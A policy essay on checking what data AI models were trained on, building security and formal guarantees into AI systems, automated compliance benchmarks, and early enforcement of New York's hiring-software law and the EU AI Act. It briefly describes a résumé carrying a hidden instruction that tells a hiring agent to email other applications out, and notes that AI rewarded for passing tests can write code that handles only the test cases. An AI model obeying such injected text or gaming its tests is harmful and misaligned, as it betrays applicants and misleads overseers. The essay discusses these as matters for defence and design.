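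A marker can't help with works that are already online. The developer's filters may also remove it. One exposure usually leaves too faint a trace, so the author has to repeat the marker many times, but developers routinely delete repeated text and strange strings of words. Banaei and colleagues also found that a model's scores on random text varied a lot between training runs. This variation could make a real trace harder to find, though it wouldn't make the one-in-1,000 figure wrong, because scores on the secret sentences vary in the same way. A test that finds no trace is therefore weak evidence that the developer respected the author's wishes.

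A passage that the model has memorised is the easiest evidence to explain to a judge. The tester gives the model the opening of a text and asks it to continue. If the model reproduces several hundred words of a distinctive text exactly, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. The tester doesn't need the model's probabilities or a reference model, and the defendant can repeat the test.

The tester has to rule out other ways the text could have reached the answer. The chatbot must not be able to search the web, since it could then copy an article it never trained on, and the prompt must not contain the passage. A match also shows only that some copy of the passage was in the training data, perhaps a long quotation in a review. Most works will never yield this kind of proof, even if the developer used them, because memorisation is much more common for texts that occur many times in the data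 and developers add filters that stop a model from reciting.

### Which data shaped an output

A text's presence in the training data doesn't show that it affected a given answer. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the text and see what changes. This is practical for a small model. For example, a hiring model trained on records of 50 of an employer's workers can be retrained 50 times, leaving out one worker each time, so an inspector could see which records lower women's scores. Retraining a large language model even once costs too much.

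Influence estimates try to predict the result without retraining. Training on a text pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which mathematicians call the gradient. If g(z) is the gradient for a training text z and g(y) the gradient for an output y, then:

influence of z on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The matrix H adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to changes in different parameters. A large positive value means that training on z and training on y would change the parameters in similar ways, so training on z probably made y more likely. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute exactly, and finding g(z) for every training text takes about as much computation as another pass through the training data. Researchers therefore approximate H and examine only texts that look relevant.

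The estimates can suggest which data a developer should inspect, but they are a poor basis for dividing liability. They assume that removing one text changes the model only slightly and predictably, and nobody can check this for a leading model by retraining it. Influence is also spread thinly, the same side effect that made the collection test misleading. An answer about physics, for example, may depend only slightly on each of thousands of papers.

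OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, searches the training data of Ai2's OLMo models for long stretches of text that match a model's response word for word. It shows the user the matching phrases and the documents that contain them. The data run to trillions of tokens, but an index allows the search to finish within seconds.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from the document the search returns. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the search misses paraphrases. But when the dispute is over whether a developer used a work, searching the full data makes statistical tests unnecessary. Banaei and colleagues used such a search to make sure their documents were new to the model. They searched about nine terabytes of published training data for passages of at least 40 words shared with their documents, and discarded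 156 candidates. Nobody outside the company can do this for a model whose training data are secret.

### Proof from a training record

A developer that keeps its data secret could still prove what it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps a record of the training run: the data in the order used, the code and settings, the random seed (which fixes all random choices), and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at regular intervals). It also gives the verifier cryptographic hashes of the record's parts, so that it can't change the record later without detection.

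The verifier then picks a few stretches of the run. For each, it starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed in the record, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used different data, the two should not match. The final checkpoint must also be the model that customers use. The enclaves and cryptographic proofs developed for test results could confirm this.

Much of this is already feasible for open models. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the order of Ai2's training data from the random seed and restarted training from a published checkpoint. That run had 24 stretches between checkpoints. If a developer had used undeclared data in 6 of them, a verifier that reran 8 stretches at random would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 6, using a third of the original training compute. If the undeclared data were all in one stretch, the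 chance would be only one in three.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. A model should predict texts better just after training on them than it did just before. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted documents had no effect until the model reached them, when the effect jumped and then gradually declined. The verifier can look for this jump in a sample of the data listed for a given stretch of training. If it is missing, the developer listed data it did not use, perhaps to make its sources look more respectable. But this check can't reveal data that the developer left off the list.

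Even a full rerun can miss small amounts of undeclared data. The same training steps give slightly different results on different chips, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, and the effect of a single undeclared novel could fall within that tolerance. The protocol therefore provides good evidence that the declared datasets account for most of the training, but weaker evidence that the developer didn't use a particular book.

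Verification also requires the developer to commit to the data before training, since it could otherwise construct a convenient record afterwards. The developer must not be free to choose the random seed, because it could try many and keep one that helps it hide something. The verifier needs chips similar to the developer's and confidential access to the data, which developers will resist giving.

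Storing checkpoints costs far less than rerunning parts of the training. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes roughly 12 bytes per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 5 terabytes for each checkpoint and about 115 terabytes for 24. If training cost $100 million, repeating one of 24 equal stretches would cost about $4 million. An authority might reserve reruns for serious disputes and otherwise use the cheaper check.

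### What could support a legal finding

The table sorts the methods by the findings they could support now, assuming the tester can meet the conditions in the last column.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The provider left out required information | None beyond the document |
| Memorised passage | Some copy of the passage was in the training data | Distinctive text; no web search |
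| Planted marker | The developer used text containing the marker | Planted before collection; secret alternatives; token probabilities |
| Test of a collection | The developer used at least part of it | Comparable unused texts; close reference model |
| Membership test of one work | Little alone; can support other evidence | Known error rate for that kind of text |
| Influence estimate | A lead for further investigation | Access to the model and its data |
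| Training record | Which data the developer used | The developer kept the record from the start |

For most individual works, only the last row offers a dependable answer, and better statistics can't supply that answer later. The Commission's template already lets providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 leave gaps in their summaries if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they explain why.

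A useful record could be fairly simple, listing the address and date of each download, the filters applied, and the files used in each stage of training. Hashes would make later changes to the list detectable, but they couldn't replace the addresses, because an author's copy would rarely match the developer's exactly. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests that companies keep an inventory of the data they scrape and timestamp it. However, the draft is meant to protect personal data, and it doesn't recommend recording which model each download was used to train, which an author would need to know.

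Developers have a good reason not to keep such records voluntarily, because a complete list of works is also a list of possible claimants. Transparency rules written without considering how anyone will use the information won't change that. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that current policies often fall short of their aims because they neglect research on effective disclosure. Requiring developers to keep a confidential record and produce it on a court's order would protect trade secrets better than publication, and would still let a judge have one author's works looked up. The law could also make it risky to keep no record, by presuming that a developer without one used the disputed work unless it can show otherwise.

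## Building security and compliance into AI systems from the start

Some kinds of safety may be easier to build in from the start than to check afterwards, as with a record of training data. Researchers in secure design try to rule out certain failures before a system goes on sale, most ambitiously by mathematical proof. Researchers in computational compliance try to turn legal duties into programs that run alongside a system and report breaches. Secure design has produced components that withstood real attacks, though mostly in ordinary software. Computational compliance so far consists of a blueprint and some benchmarks.

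### Ordinary security measures

Conventional computer security provides much of the protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

Data integrity means nobody can change the training data unnoticed. A vendor of hiring software can compute a hash of each file when it arrives, keep the hashes on a separate system, and check the files against them before training. This detects later tampering, but not records that were already false when they arrived.

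A developer can protect a model's weights by encrypting them, letting very few employees copy them, and limiting how much data leaves the servers. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief who could send out only 10 gigabytes a day would need 80 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

Least privilege means giving an AI agent only the permissions its task requires. An applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé telling the hiring agent to email all the other applications to an outside address. If the agent cannot send email, the attack fails even if the model follows the instruction. The applicant could still trick the agent into giving that one résumé a high score, because the agent needs to be able to score résumés to do its job.

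Developers also build on other people's models and software libraries. A digital signature shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the component is any good. A system can block any component that is unsigned.

An inspector can check several of these measures without understanding the model, for instance by reading the agent's list of permissions or trying to load an unsigned file. This makes those measures among the easier parts of Article 15 to enforce.

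### European money for the harder attacks

Signatures and permissions don't protect against an input that a model misreads, or against poisoned records from a trusted supplier. SecureAI, a call for proposals under the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, addresses both problems. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) runs the call, which has a budget of €21.2 million. It covers models that resist manipulation, ways of detecting attacks and poisoned data, and techniques that keep data confidential. RVO, the Dutch agency that advises applicants, expects four or five projects of about three years, according to its *Horizon Europe* page, or an average of €4.2 million to €5.3 million each.

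Applications closed on 15 September 2026. A three-year project that starts in 2027 will finish in 2030 at the earliest, about two years after the duties for hiring software begin to apply. Projects are expected to take account of the AI Act, but the call's published description doesn't require tests that an authority could run. A detector for poisoned data could be such a test if it works on a vendor's files without the vendor's help, so the Commission could make this a condition of later grants at little cost.

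A sister call offers €20 million for securing software and hardware development, including supply chains. According to BayFOR's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission plans new Horizon Europe calls by the end of 2026 and during 2027, and a European AI Evaluation Infrastructure for assessing advanced models. That infrastructure would be closer to what the AI Office needs, though many of the plan's measures are still strategic intentions.

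### Proof in place of testing

Better defences still leave the tester with a sample of a system's behaviour, and an attacker may find the case that the sample missed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to replace the sample with a proof that covers every case its assumptions allow. The proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
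- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

An AI system can remain a black box if a verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A standardised set of tests, roughly what the AI Act requires for the most capable models, is at level 2.

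### A car that has to stop

Driving is one of their examples, and a simplified version shows how the parts fit together. The specification is that the car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the brakes take hold within 0.5 seconds and then slow the car by at least a = 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second:

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/(2a)

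A neural network drives the car, but a simple backup controller brakes before the gap to an obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The proof uses a margin, m = gap − v²/(2a), from the moment the brakes take hold. If the car slows at exactly the assumed rate, both terms shrink equally fast and the margin stays the same. If it slows faster, the margin grows. When the car stops, v is zero and the margin equals the gap, so a car that starts braking with a positive margin stops short of the obstacle, whatever its speed. The verifier does not need to analyse the neural network, because the backup controller overrides it.

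On ice, the brakes may slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, which makes the stopping distance 110 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption is false, and a car that brakes 50 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 56 km/h. The designer could assume ice everywhere, which is safe but makes the car keep a needlessly long distance on a dry road. A better solution is a monitor that measures the grip and slows the car when the assumption no longer holds.

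The proof also assumes the gap is known. If the camera misses the obstacle, the backup controller never brakes. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what every obstacle looks like, so the world model must include a failure rate for the camera. Engineers can measure that rate only by testing, so even in this bounded task the guarantee depends partly on tests.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. The true figures may be much better, since most errors in the model won't cause a crash, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

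### An assistant that must not give harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether telling someone to stop taking a medicine is harmful depends on the illness, the dose and what the person does next. The world model would have to cover medicine and human behaviour, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

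The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. The specification could also use a simpler proxy for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics. However, a capable system that optimises against a proxy tends to find cases where the proxy differs from actual harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

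Hiring software is somewhere between the car and the chatbot. A verifier could prove that a scoring program gives an application the same score whatever name is on it, because this property involves only the program's inputs and outputs and needs no world model. Proving that the software won't disadvantage women among next year's applicants would require a model of who will apply and an agreed measure of disadvantage.

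### The dispute over the world model

Critics of the proposal mostly accept that the proofs would be valid but doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model and specification. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one kind of proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

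Nora Ammann, who now directs the UK's research programme on the subject, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a proof can rely on a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. The specification can also cover much less than everything people value, since it only has to define the states the system must not enter. If long-term guarantees aren't possible, the verifier can cover a short period, after which a backup takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

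These replies work well for the car, where assuming weak brakes gives a true but inexact model and the driver loses only some speed. They work much less well for the chatbot. A model of human behaviour loose enough to be certainly true would have to allow that a reader might do almost anything after reading an answer, so the verifier would reject nearly every answer. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and what share of economically valuable work AI could do if it were confined to tasks with formal proofs. The post doesn't settle either question. One of its examples is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but the approximation has no certified error limit, so the example is better evidence that models can be useful than that they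 can be guaranteed.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, called it "vaporware" in another comment and asked for a demonstration project.

### What provers have demonstrated

The best demonstrations of security by design so far involve conventional software. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used components with machine-checked proofs of correctness, such as the operating system kernel seL4. Attack teams tried to break into real systems containing these components, including a crewed helicopter, but failed to compromise the components. This is good evidence that proofs can make programs secure by design when their correct behaviour can be defined exactly.

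For neural networks, the prototypes are much smaller. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers extracted its method as ordinary program code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker called it a toy example. Addition also has a perfect specification, which harmful advice and fair hiring lack.

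### The UK programme changes direction

According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million. That is more than twice the SecureAI budget. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

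The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA reported that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have most of the required abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and refocused the programme's applications on cybersecurity.

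In the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA gives the related reason that developers have made powerful AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful model without one.

The programme now aims to let groups of AI agents build and verify critical software. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams either to build verified components or to attack them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations. The earlier projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One project's team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. It is now testing applications with companies.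 The whole programme finishes at the end of 2027.

ARIA changed course because AI advanced faster than the agency expected, not because a proof failed, so none of this refutes guaranteed safe AI. But a verified firewall would show that software can be made secure, which HACMS had already shown. The critics asked for a demonstration on general-purpose AI, and there has not yet been one.

### What cheaper proofs change

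Proofs about software used to take so much specialist labour that few companies could afford them for large programs. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematics, and the same skill applies to software. A vendor might soon be able to prove cheaply that its permission system never gives a hiring agent access to email. Proofs are also harder to game than tests. An AI system rewarded for passing tests can write code that handles only the test cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

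*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out four conditions under which an accepted proof protects the system in use. The proof checker must reject invalid proofs, and its logic must not prove false statements. The mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. Using AI to write proofs faster and at lower cost doesn't secure any of these conditions. For example, it doesn't make the world model more accurate or define "harmful".

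As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes will concentrate in the specification. An AI agent that writes both the specification and the proof could correctly prove something useless, for example that hiring software never produces a negative score. Ammann's plan therefore funds tools that help people examine specifications and find hidden assumptions. An inspector who receives a proof should first read the statement it proves, then confirm that the proof applies to the version on sale. The hashes and enclaves used in audits would help with the second step.

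### A program that inspects and a program that repairs

Many duties in the AI Act concern records, data and procedures, which a safety proof would not cover. One estimate puts a single compliance assessment at up to two and a half days of work, and another puts the total cost of compliance as high as €400,000 for some types of system. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people can't keep up with systems that change constantly, and that software will have to handle compliance.

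The blueprint has two programs. The "Inspector" receives up-to-date information about every legally relevant part of the system, including its data, model, logs and documents. If it finds a breach, it reports which provision the system violates and where. The "Mechanic" then picks a repair, such as retraining a biased model, deleting poisoned records, or adding noise during training to keep the model from leaking personal data. The Inspector checks again, and the cycle repeats until it finds no breach. If the two get stuck in a loop, an overall controller can pause the system.

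For hiring software, the Inspector might calculate the impact ratio for every job each night. If a ratio falls below a preset limit, the Inspector would send the Mechanic the job, the data set and the relevant part of Article 10. However, a repair could require a new conformity assessment, because the Act requires one after a substantial modification unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment.

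Errors matter more in an automatic cycle than in an occasional audit. An Inspector that wrongly reports a breach in 1% of its checks would trigger three or four unnecessary repairs a year if it ran every night. Marino and Lane consider it more serious to pass a system that breaks the law, and the cycle makes that error more likely. If the Inspector wrongly passes 5% of failed repairs, a Mechanic that makes ten failed attempts has a 40% chance of getting one approved. Marino and Lane suggest that the Inspector could belong to an auditor or regulator while the developer keeps the Mechanic. That would help, particularly if the regulator ran checks that the Mechanic had never encountered.

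The blueprint has no prototype. Marino and Lane propose to test such programs on complete "snapshots" of AI systems, labelled with experts' findings, but those labels can't be reliable where experts disagree about the law. They also acknowledge that some duties may depend on technical problems that nobody knows how to solve, and that no program could fix these.

### COMPL-AI turns articles into benchmarks

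Part of an Inspector already exists in COMPL-AI, a free set of tests for language models from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six principles in the Act's preamble, found the articles related to each, translated them into technical requirements, and attached benchmarks. Article 50, for example, requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, and counts how often the model correctly denies being human.

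Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. All 12 models are now obsolete, so the scores matter less than the problems with the tests.

Every model got a perfect score for protecting personal data, because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised data in any of them, and zero for traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text. Guldimann and colleagues couldn't test the training data because they had no access to it, and they found no adequate tool for measuring whether a model's output can be explained. For the related duty to make outputs interpretable, they measured how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is useful to know but wouldn't tell an applicant why they were rejected.

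Averaging scores can also hide a weak result. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, but high marks for privacy and for social and environmental well-being raised its overall score to 0.72. A provider can't make up for a breach of one article by doing well on another, so an authority would need a separate result for each duty. It would also need to test the finished product, because COMPL-AI examines only the language model. For example, one of its fairness tests checks whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex. A model could pass that test and still discriminate when used in an employer's hiring system.

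Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. COMPL-AI's most useful result may be the list of duties for which they found no good test, since funders could work through that list.

### AIReg-Bench tests the reading of documents

A language model could read a provider's technical documentation faster than a lawyer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it would reach the same conclusions. Companies publish almost none of this documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and five articles of the EU AI Act, with three excerpts for each combination. The instructions steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

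Six people with legal training rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people rating each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Two raters accounted for much of the disagreement, one consistently strict and the other lenient. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786. On one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5.

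Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each rating with the median of the three experts' ratings. They used weighted kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It penalises large disagreements far more than small ones.

| Model | Agreement with the median expert | Average difference from the experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
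| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.225 stricter |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.067 stricter |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.242 more lenient |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.458 more lenient |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.742 more lenient |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Newer models would probably do at least as well. These results don't show that the model is more reliable than a lawyer. Its 0.863 and the lawyers' 0.651 are different statistics, and a median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them.

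o3 mini, the weakest model, gave a higher rating than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Overly high ratings are the more harmful error, because an authority using o3 mini to decide which files need a closer look would miss many that do. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but lowered its agreement with the experts, so a stricter prompt does not adequately solve the problem.

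The test may also be easier than the real task. A language model wrote the excerpts and planted the breaches, whereas a real provider has a reason to hide them. The experts generally found the excerpts plausible, but each excerpt concerns a single article, and a real assessment involves long exchanges with the company. More fundamentally, a model that reads documents can't tell whether the bias test they describe took place. Such models are probably best used to sort files and point out gaps, with a person deciding whether a provider has broken the rules.

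Commercial compliance checkers are also limited by the information users give them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes products that assess a system from the user's own description, questionnaire answers or uploaded files. A company that describes its system wrongly, even by accident, will get the wrong answer. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight AI assistants on 110 expert questions about the Act. Such a test can show whether an assistant answers questions about the law correctly, but not whether a product complies with it.

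### Which duties a program can check

Most duties in the Act combine something a program can measure with something a person has to decide.

| Duty | What software can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Report models trained with more than 10^25 operations | The count, if the records are genuine | Whether the model deserves an exception |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Whether the system says so | Whether it is obvious without being told |
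| Keep logs | Whether entries are missing or altered | Which events matter for this use |
| Examine data for bias | Ratios and error rates for each job | Which measure applies and what gap is acceptable |
| Allow human oversight | Whether the stop function works and how often staff overrule the system | Whether staff understand it well enough to overrule it |
| Reach appropriate accuracy and security | Error rates, permissions, signatures, known attacks | What level is appropriate |
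| Manage risk | Whether the file lists risks and tests | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The delayed harmonised standards could settle some of these decisions once for every product, such as the acceptable gap for hiring software, and a program could then apply them. It is harder to settle in advance whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on who might be hurt and what the system is for. A program can gather the evidence for that decision, but the authority still has to make it and defend it in court.

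## What happened when regulators began to enforce

Regulators have begun to enforce AI rules in New York City and the European Union, and in both places the first obstacle they met was the scope of the law rather than a missing test. New York's law on hiring software specifies the statistic to compute, but largely leaves employers to decide whether the law covers them. The EU's AI Office has strong powers over general-purpose models, but lawyers disagree about whether it can use them while a developer is still testing a model.

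### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and made New York City the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must get an independent audit every year, publish it online, and tell applicants that software will assess them. The audit gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

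In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit online and 12 had a notice.

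Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers send only to applicants.

### Why a missing audit proves little

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a rate of 5% reflects mass evasion, because the law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the software's ranking as one of several equal factors doesn't need an audit, so the law might cover only one of two employers that use the same product on the same applicants.

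*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. It may still be waiting for an auditor. It may be keeping its audit private, may have sent its notices by email or post, or may have put the documents where applicants won't find them. Only some of these are breaches, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law. The paper calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that a count of audits would not include.

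The published results are probably not typical of the market. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, have ratios below that, and several said clients had paid for audits and then not published them. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published one as evidence of discrimination. An employer with a low ratio may therefore find it safer to break the city's law by not publishing the audit.

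The city's rules let employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data, which may also have raised the ratios. In the pymetrics records, pooling hid gaps at particular jobs. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removed 20% of the ratios.

More audits appeared later, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew to be public by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

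### One problem found, at least 17 missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

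The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. According to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

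The Comptroller's staff did better on the same companies, so part of the problem was how the department reviewed them. Better training and a clear checklist would help with that. The 17 breaches the Comptroller found are only "potential", presumably because its staff also couldn't always tell whether the law covered an employer.

Because the department finds so few problems, employers have little reason to fear a penalty. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day). An employer with a 1 in 17 chance of being caught when examined would face an expected penalty of about $32,000 a year. The true figure is much lower because the department never examines most employers.

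The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department promised to adopt most of them (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and to look for breaches more actively, but the law may limit its ability to do so. According to *Null Compliance*, enforcement depends on complaints, and the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative or demand records. Applicants who don't know software rejected them have no reason to complain.

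Research could make these audits easier to compare by developing a standard procedure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the omission. But a standard procedure would not lead employers to commission an audit if they say the law doesn't apply to them.

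The city could do more by changing the law to require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims the law doesn't apply to it, to explain why. A false statement would then itself break the law, and the department would know which employers to examine. The EU's AI Act already avoids part of New York's problem because it puts the main duties on the company that develops the software and classifies ranking candidates as a high-risk use, however much weight an employer gives the result.

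### How many people enforce the AI Act

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to about 165, mainly because they count different groups. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a total from around September 2025. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports the figures the Commission gave the European Parliament before its enforcement powers began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts only the two units that do most of the enforcement, while the news site Forkast counts the whole Office after the latest recruitment.

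| Who is counted | When | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Office | About September 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer |
| Whole Office | Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Whole Office, including recruits from summer 2026 | August 2026 or later | About 165 | Forkast |
| Compliance and safety units together | Late July 2026 | 71 | Politis |
| Safety unit | Before August 2026 | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
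| Safety unit | Late July 2026 | 36 | Stan |

The AI Office's total headcount is a poor measure of its enforcement capacity. One of its five units supports and funds research in AI and robotics, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. The compliance unit, which has roughly 30 to 35 people, handles investigations and penalties. The safety unit identifies systemic risks and works out how to test for them. The two figures for the safety unit may differ because staff left or were counted differently.

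The Commission expects about 40 more posts in these two enforcement units during 2027. If it fills all of them and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. The new posts would bring the whole Office to at least 180 people, based on the later total of 140. Forkast's figure of 165 may come from adding the posts to the 2025 total of 125.

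Neither number comes from a measured workload, since nobody yet knows how long a full evaluation of a leading model takes. The Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies. It now has 71 staff, or about two per company, and they also have many other duties.

### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

The AI Office had €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with, according to figures Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The UK institute had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although it has no AI law to enforce.

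More money would not solve all of the Office's hiring problems. Its job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more, whereas the UK institute can pay above normal civil service rates. The Office's staff must be EU citizens, and it is under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs.

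Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In 2025 the Office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. The Commission later put the number at just over 140, which suggests that the Office missed its target or lost staff. At least two people left for the UK institute in 2025. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following September. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now holds it.

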